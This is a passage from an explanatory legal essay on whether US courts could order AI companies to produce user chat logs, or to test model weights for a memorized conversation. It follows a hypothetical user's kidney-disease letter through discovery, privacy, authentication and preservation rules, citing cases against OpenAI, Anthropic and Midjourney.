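Even a perfect copy of the letter might not give Calder a copyright claim, because the hospital or the doctor who wrote it would normally own the copyright. She would own any copyright in her own messages, but a short question such as "What does this mean?" is unlikely to be protected. The hospital might have a claim but might not want to bring it. Even if Calder agreed to training when she accepted the company's terms, that wouldn't give the company the hospital's permission.

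GEMA didn't have to prove that Suno had trained on its songs, because Suno didn't dispute it. Calder's difficulty may be closest to that of Like Company, which couldn't show that Google had used its articles to train Gemini, even though it had published them openly. Calder's letter was never public, so unless the model reproduced it, she would probably need the AI company's training records to show that the company had trained on it.

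## Whether a court could order conversations produced from the weights

Courts have ordered AI companies to hand over millions of users' conversations, all from chat logs. The orders came in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents and data. No published order appears to have required a company to recover a conversation from a model's weights, so a party seeking such an order would be relying on untested arguments.

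### Logs by the million

The largest orders to produce conversations are in the copyright lawsuits that the *New York Times*, other news publishers and a group of authors brought against OpenAI in New York. In July 2025, the plaintiffs asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, and the plaintiffs accepted. In October, OpenAI proposed to search those 20 million itself and hand over only those involving the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

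The judges considered even unrelated conversations relevant because they could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. A letter about kidney disease could therefore end up in a lawsuit about journalism. Any one chat is unlikely to be included, since the sample of 20 million is at most about one in a thousand of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI was keeping. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes deleted, temporary and enterprise chats.

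In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, and told the two sides to agree on how to de-identify them, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to block regurgitation. Later logs show only what got past the filter, so the older ones are better evidence of what the weights can reproduce.

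In California, music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics obtained 5 million pairs of prompts and outputs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) gives the numbers behind that figure, which fit the standard formula for sampling something rare:

n = z²(1 − p) / (r²p)

Here n is the sample size, p is the expected share of pairs that matter to the case, r is the margin of error as a fraction of p, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Both sides accepted a p of 0.00006, or 6 pairs in 100,000. The publishers wanted a 5% margin, which requires about 26 million pairs. Anthropic wanted 25%, which requires about 1 million. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen chose a margin of roughly 11.3%. Half of the pairs had to come from the weeks before the lawsuit and half from the five months after it.

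At that rate, about 300 of the 5 million pairs should involve song lyrics. This kind of sampling measures how often something happens, but it is a poor way to find one person's conversation.

### How the judges weighed users' privacy

Stein agreed with Wang that three safeguards adequately protected ChatGPT's users: the sample was a tiny part of the logs, OpenAI had de-identified it, and a protective order restricted who could see it and how they could use it. OpenAI compared the logs to secretly recorded phone calls, which an earlier case had treated as highly private. Stein rejected the comparison because users had typed their messages to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep them. He also held that Wang didn't have to choose the least burdensome method of disclosure. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes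 his conclusion that she "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against relevance.

The de-identification is the weakest of these safeguards. Anderson Kill says it is unclear how thorough it was. Software that removes the name "Ruth Calder" may leave in her niece's wedding and her kidney biopsy, which together could identify her. The publishers, by contrast, complain that OpenAI redacted the logs so heavily that they became "unusable".

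Van Keulen also recognised that Claude's users had a privacy interest. She thought it impractical, if not impossible, to redact every pair, so she let Anthropic mark all of them "Confidential". She allowed a stricter label, which lets only the other side's lawyers see the material, for two of Anthropic's training datasets because competitors could profit from them. If a company had copied a chat from its logs into such a dataset, the training copy would have had the stricter label, but to protect the company rather than the user.

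Much of this reasoning would not help a company that had to hand over weights. The company could not produce one-thousandth of a model as a sample, because the fragment would not work, and it could not redact names from a file of weights. The nearest equivalent to redaction is unlearning, which often leaves the information behind. Only the protective order would work in much the same way.

### Chats that users had deleted

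On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang ordered OpenAI to save all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025). Four months earlier, she had refused a request to preserve everything and had asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. She issued the May order after OpenAI still hadn't said in its later responses whether it would do so.

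Stein declined to narrow the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That may be true of some users, but Calder would have deleted her chat because it contained a diagnosis. In October 2025, the court ended the duty to save newly deleted chats, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025).

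On 9 July 2026, the publishers, who file together as the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable by compressing them, and that some deletions came after Wang's order. They also allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it couldn't readily search its logs and training data, and that its own witness later testified otherwise. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that OpenAI didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press.

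The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs, find that ChatGPT's outputs include substantial regurgitation, and tell the jury so. No ruling on the motion appears to have been published. The ruling matters because OpenAI cited the sample in a brief of 23 October. Its expert found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI says the publishers' experts found similarly low rates. But the sample excluded deleted chats, so if Stein's inference is right, the true rate may be higher.

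### Whether Rule 34 covers weights

Suppose Calder, now in Los Angeles, deletes the chat containing her letter, and the company deletes the log. She then sues the company for training on the letter after she had opted out. Her life insurer separately sues to cancel her policy, claiming that she hid her kidney disease when she applied, and wants the deleted chat to prove that she knew about the disease. Both cases are in federal court, and in each a party asks for the conversation to be recovered from the weights.

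Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party demand electronically stored information, including data "stored in any medium from which information can be obtained", if necessary after the responding party translates it into a usable form. The committee that introduced the term "electronically stored information" in 2006 meant it to cover future kinds of computer data. The company stores the weights as an electronic file, so Calder could ask for that file. It is less clear whether her letter is information that someone can obtain from it.

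Her lawyer could describe extraction as translation, like decrypting or decompressing a file, but the comparison works only for text that the model has demonstrably memorized. Decryption can't produce a letter that was never in the file, whereas a model will readily write a clinic letter to anyone named in the prompt. A ruling that weights are a copy under copyright law would help her lawyer but wouldn't settle the matter, because Rule 34 concerns information rather than copies.

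Rule 34 also applies only to things in a party's "possession, custody, or control". The company Calder is suing has its model's weights, so she can easily meet this requirement. It would be harder to meet if she sued a hospital that used the chatbot through an API, because the hospital can send the model questions but has no right to its weights. If the hospital had downloaded an open model, it would have the weights.

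The insurer has a bigger problem, because the chatbot company is not a party to its lawsuit. The insurer would have to subpoena the company, and courts protect outsiders from burdensome demands more than they protect parties. In September 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make OpenAI and Anthropic give evidence to authors and publishers suing Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026). The evidence sought included how well the two companies' models generate literary text. A request to search those models for somebody's chat would be more intrusive.

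### Whether the search would be worth the trouble

Under Rule 26, parties can obtain only information that is relevant and "proportional to the needs of the case". Judges consider, among other things, how much is at stake, who has access to the information, how much it would help, and what it would cost to produce.

Calder doesn't have to prove her case to get discovery. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors wanted the datasets that Meta used for fine-tuning, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recognised that they couldn't prove the datasets contained their books without seeing them. They only had to show that the search was "a worthwhile endeavor" given the factors in Rule 26.

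By that standard, Calder should ask for the training dataset before the weights. An engineer could search it for her phone number, and a match would show directly that the company had trained on her letter. Courts have ordered this kind of disclosure. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that in January 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give authors' lawyers a dataset it had used to train GPT-4. But a request has to fit the claim. In its *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to give Midjourney's other datasets to artists who were suing over images from LAION, a public collection.

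The weights matter to Calder only if the training copy is gone too. Even then, a test that failed to recover the letter would be weak evidence against her, because a model can train on a letter once and keep almost no trace of it.

The insurer's request would probably fail as disproportionate. The insurer wants to know whether Calder had a diagnosis on a certain date, and the hospital has a record of that. A judge would have little reason to order an experiment on a language model when the insurer could ask the hospital for a copy of the letter.

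Rule 26 also lets a party refuse to search sources that are "not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost". The party has to identify those sources and, if challenged, prove the burden. The judge can still order a search for good cause. Companies have usually made this argument about old backup tapes. A company can easily access weights it uses every day, but it may be hard to extract the text from them.

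The burden depends heavily on what the requesting party already has. The company could test the model on Calder's own copy of the letter in a few seconds, but the insurer has no copy, so its search would have no clear end. Minerva26's *Disney v. Midjourney* (2026) says that a database of everything a program has produced for its users has "no natural stopping point". A search of a model would be even harder to limit because a model, unlike a database, has no last entry.

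A judge who found a request relevant but excessive could order part of it. In *Britannica v. Perplexity*, the court thought all of the additional data relevant but didn't make Perplexity, an AI search company, produce all of it. The court ordered the company to produce one more snapshot of the data its chatbot retrieves from and to make six more months of other data available for inspection, according to ACEDS's *The AI Company Is the Evidence Now*. The equivalent for Calder might be a single test on one model, with a fixed number of attempts.

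### Is a prompt a database query?

American courts generally don't make a party create a new document. But they often order companies to query a database and produce the result, even if nobody had compiled that report before. The company in Calder's case would argue that prompting a model creates new text, while her lawyer would argue that it is a query.

The lawyer has a point when the model's output is predictable. With greedy decoding, the same weights and prompt should give the same answer each time, apart from small technical variations. If the model completes "We will ring you on" with Calder's full number, the answer is much like a database query result.

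A database can reliably report that it has no entry for a person, but a model usually can't. If asked for the phone number of someone who wasn't in its training data, a model may refuse or write a number anyway. Most of what a model writes is new text, even when it looks like a record. An answer is a retrieved record if the model memorized it and a new document if it didn't, and nobody knows which until someone tests for memorization.

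Rule 34 offers a way around this because it lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronically stored information, as well as have it produced. Calder could ask to test the weights without asserting what the test would find. She would get a measurement, such as the rank of her phone number among random alternatives, and the company wouldn't have to concede that the weights contained any conversation. This is probably her best argument under the rule, although no court appears to have accepted it for a user's chat.

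### The order that mentions weights

One discovery order does name model weights, but it concerns companies that build image generators, and the AI company asked for the weights. Disney and other studios are suing Midjourney for letting subscribers generate pictures of their characters. Midjourney sought information about the studios' own use of AI. On 15 June 2026, Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin ordered the studios to produce documents "sufficient to show" their development or training of AI that would generate images or videos featuring their characters for consumers. According to *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (Tushnet, 2026), the documents could include "training datasets, datasources, or model weights".

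That wording means a party may have to disclose weights, which is useful to Calder, but it doesn't cover searching them for text. The studios had to show what they were building, but nobody had to prompt a model or search it for a particular picture. Midjourney has since asked District Judge John Kronstadt to overturn parts of the order. At a hearing, he questioned the limits on what the studios had to disclose, according to Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case*.

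The same court again relied on logs to find out what Midjourney's subscribers had made. According to Twigger's *Verifiable Sampling for AI Prompts and Outputs*, it issued a protocol on 10 August 2026 for taking a statistical sample of private prompts and outputs.

The *New York Times* asked a question closer to Calder's in its first requests to OpenAI, in February 2024. According to the News Plaintiffs' motion, it requested documents showing how much of its content "is stored in" the training datasets or the models, and in what form. If OpenAI had already tested its models for memorized articles, a report of those tests would answer the request. Calder could make the same request, and a company would find it much harder to refuse to hand over an existing report than to refuse to run a new experiment.

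### Inspection instead of handover

A company would object that its weights are trade secrets. A court can still order trade secrets disclosed under restrictions. In disputes over source code, for example, experts often read the code on a secured computer that they can't copy from. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, parties are adapting these arrangements for training data, which is far too large for anyone to read.

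OpenAI set up such an arrangement, which the parties call the sandbox, to let the publishers search its training data. At first the publishers had to work in a single room in San Francisco on laptops that OpenAI provided. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how the publishers' programs and search results on one of the sandbox's two virtual machines were later deleted. The *Times* blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed improper use of the machine. By then the *Times* had spent more than 150 hours on the search. The parties appear to have settled on matching web addresses and six-word sequences, and OpenAI agreed to do more of the work.

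Inspecting weights would need similar equipment and more expertise. Six-word matching works on a dataset because the dataset contains the words, but the only way to look for a text in weights is to run the model. The table shows what Calder or her opponent could get from three different orders.

| Order | What it would provide | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the weights | Any test, with any prompt, for as long as the protective order allows | Exposes the company's main product and anyone else's memorized data |
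| Run an agreed test | A measured result for one letter on one model | Misses anything the test wasn't designed to find |
| Produce the model's answers to a prompt | Text that reads like a conversation | May be invention |

An agreed test would suit Calder best. Both sides would choose the model version, the prompts, the number of attempts and the comparison letters before anyone saw a result. The company would turn off its output filter, memory feature and web search, so that only the weights could supply the text. A neutral expert could run the test on the company's computers and would report every attempt, including the failures. No one outside the company would need to see the weights, and the only private data in the prompts would be hers.

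Cen and colleagues argue more generally that different types of access can often substitute for one another, so a court should ask what a party needs to prove and choose a combination that lets them prove it. Limited access to a model might be enough if it came with good documentation and enough computing power.

They also describe why Calder might never get that far. A company can object that she hasn't shown she needs access, which she can't show without access. They call this a Catch-22 and the wider problem the "privatization of proof". Their best evidence comes from TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA samples for criminal trials. They found 24 proceedings in which defendants fought for its source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

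The figure is only a rough guide to Calder's chances, because criminal defendants asking for source code are in a different position from civil plaintiffs asking for a test. A related case shows why descriptions of a system may not be enough. When experts obtained the code of a similar program, FST, they found that it ignored some of the weaker evidence, which tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Nothing in the program's documentation had revealed this. Similarly, a company's statement that its models don't store conversations describes how the system is supposed to work, and an independent test could show whether it worked that way.

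Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for such disputes, built on existing ideas such as relevance, proportionality and necessity. The legal claim is the baseline for how much access is reasonable. This would favour Calder over the insurer, because her claim is about the training and the insurer's is about her health.

### Laws on disclosing communications

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, could also block the insurer's subpoena. With some exceptions, it bars companies that carry or store the public's electronic messages from disclosing their contents. Courts have generally held that the Act has no exception for civil subpoenas, so people who want someone's emails for a lawsuit usually have to get them from that person instead of the email provider. The Act does allow disclosure with the user's consent, so Calder could let the company disclose her chat, and the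 Act would not stop her from getting her own messages in her own lawsuit.

Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. An email company only carries Calder's message to her sister, but a chatbot company's own software processes the messages she sends it and generates the replies. A court might therefore treat the chatbot company as the intended recipient, and an intended recipient can consent to disclosure on its own.

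Training further weakens the company's position. For storage and processing services, the Act protects messages only if the provider isn't authorised to access their contents for other purposes. A user who lets a company train on her chats has arguably given it that authority. If this argument succeeded, chats eligible for training would have less protection than chats whose owners had opted out.

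The Act protects the contents of communications that a service carries or maintains for its users. A model's weights are not kept for Calder, and she can't retrieve anything from them, so an insurer could argue that the Act doesn't apply to the weights. But if her letter can be recovered word for word, a judge may be reluctant to let the insurer get from the weights what it couldn't get from the log. No court appears to have decided the point.

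### Proving that an output is a real conversation

Suppose a court allows a test in the insurer's case, and the model writes a letter to Ruth Calder about early kidney disease. To have the letter admitted as evidence, the insurer must still offer enough proof under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence for a jury to find that the letter is what the insurer says it is.

How hard the text is to authenticate depends on what the insurer claims it is. If the insurer claims only that this model produced this text on a certain day, the person who ran the test can testify to that. If it claims that the text is the letter Calder pasted into a chatbot, it has to show that the model reproduced the letter from its training data rather than making it up. That would require the comparisons with invented names and similar letters described earlier. The rule allows proof that a process "produces an accurate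 result". A log database easily meets that standard because engineers designed it to return what users typed. A language model is designed to produce plausible text, so its general quality is no evidence that a particular letter is accurate.

Even if the model reproduced the letter perfectly, its output would lack the account, the date, and the record of who wrote each message that the log of Calder's chat had. Without these, the letter might have come from somewhere else. The insurer also needs to show that Calder knew about her disease before she applied for the policy. The end of the model's training data would give only a latest possible date for the letter, which might be months after her application.

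For the same reason, an output is weak evidence of what a person said. Hearsay rules generally exclude out-of-court statements offered as proof that they are true, but they don't exclude an opponent's own statements. If Calder wrote "I've known about my kidneys for years" to a chatbot, the insurer could use a log of that message against her. If a model generated the sentence under her name, it wouldn't count as her statement until someone proved that she had typed it. The model also isn't a witness, and nobody can cross-examine it about where the words came from.

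Another rule normally requires a party to produce the original document to prove its contents. Other evidence is allowed if the original is lost and the party offering the evidence didn't destroy it in bad faith. The insurer could argue that the model's output is such evidence of the deleted chat. Even if the court agreed, the insurer would still have to show that the output matches the original.

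Either side would need an expert, whose method must be reliable and fit the facts of the case under Rule 702. Judges can draw on extraction research for questions about the method, such as how often it flags text that a model has never seen. Without that rate, a jury can't tell whether a match is remarkable. In August 2025, a federal rules committee published a draft Rule 707 that would apply the same standard to machine output offered without an expert.

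Selective evidence is a separate danger. Suppose the insurer's lawyers generate 100 letters to Ruth Calder, and 20 of them happen to mention early kidney disease. The lawyers could show the court one of the 20 and not mention the rest. Courts have made this easier by protecting lawyers' unused test prompts. In the Anthropic case, van Keulen refused to make the publishers disclose the prompts they hadn't relied on, though Anthropic argued that a few successes might have taken hundreds of failures. She left Anthropic free to ask for specific facts later. Richlin also protected the studios' unused prompts.

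Both judges were following a sound principle, that one side shouldn't get to read the other side's preparations for trial. But Tushnet, a copyright scholar, objects that these rulings make it harder to find out how difficult it was to get an infringing output. The objection is stronger for private chats, where the number of attempts can determine whether an output is evidence of anything. An expert who testifies usually has to disclose the data behind their opinion, which would help reveal the number of attempts if the expert ran the prompts. If both sides agree on a test, they avoid the problem because they both see every result.

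### Keeping the weights after the logs are gone

A company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e), if it loses electronic information because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information cannot be restored or replaced, the judge may order measures to repair the harm. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the lost information was unfavourable, also require a finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the information.

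If a company deleted Calder's log but a model could still recite the conversation, the company might argue that the model could "restore or replace" the log, so nothing was lost. It would be relying on memorization, which AI companies usually play down. The argument couldn't work for logs in bulk. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights would have room for about 180 bits from each of 20 billion conversations, even if it stored nothing else. That is about five phone numbers as long as Calder's, far too little for a conversation.

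Weights can still be evidence of how the model would respond to a given prompt, which the logs don't show. If Calder claims that the company's chatbot revealed her diagnosis to strangers, the version that did so is the best evidence. Cen and colleagues point out that companies update and retire models, which can prevent anyone from examining the one responsible. Her claim would justify keeping that version, whether or not the logs survive. If she claims only that the company trained on her letter, the dataset is better evidence, and a duty to keep the weights is more plausible if the dataset no longer exists.

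Keeping the weights would not cost much. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The company would also need to save the software and settings that ran the model. Wang's order put a much larger burden on OpenAI, because it covered all newly deleted output logs. But that order didn't mention weights, and no published order appears to have required a company to keep a model because a user's conversation might be in it.

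A duty to preserve weights would conflict with a duty to unlearn. If the company removes Calder's letter from its only copy of the model, it may both comply with a deletion request and destroy evidence in a lawsuit. Iruda's users faced a similar problem when, as they were preparing to sue, Scatter Lab announced that it would destroy its database and model.

Wang's order suggests a way to do both. She told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" the deleted logs, keeping them apart from the data it used every day. A company could likewise store a copy of the old weights securely, let only the court's chosen expert use them, and give the public a retrained or unlearned version. The GDPR and California's statute both have exceptions to deletion for legal claims, though a European regulator might not accept an American court's order as sufficient reason on its own.

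The locked copy would need good security, because someone with the models from before and after unlearning can compare them to work out what the company removed. The company would also have to delete the copy when the case ended, or the exception would let it permanently keep what people had asked it to remove.

Calder can reduce the conflict by choosing the order of her requests. If she asks for unlearning first and it works, she may lose her only chance to show that the model had memorized her letter. She would do better to ask the company to save the weights and run the agreed test, and to demand removal afterwards. In the meantime, an output filter could stop the chatbot from giving strangers her number without destroying the evidence.
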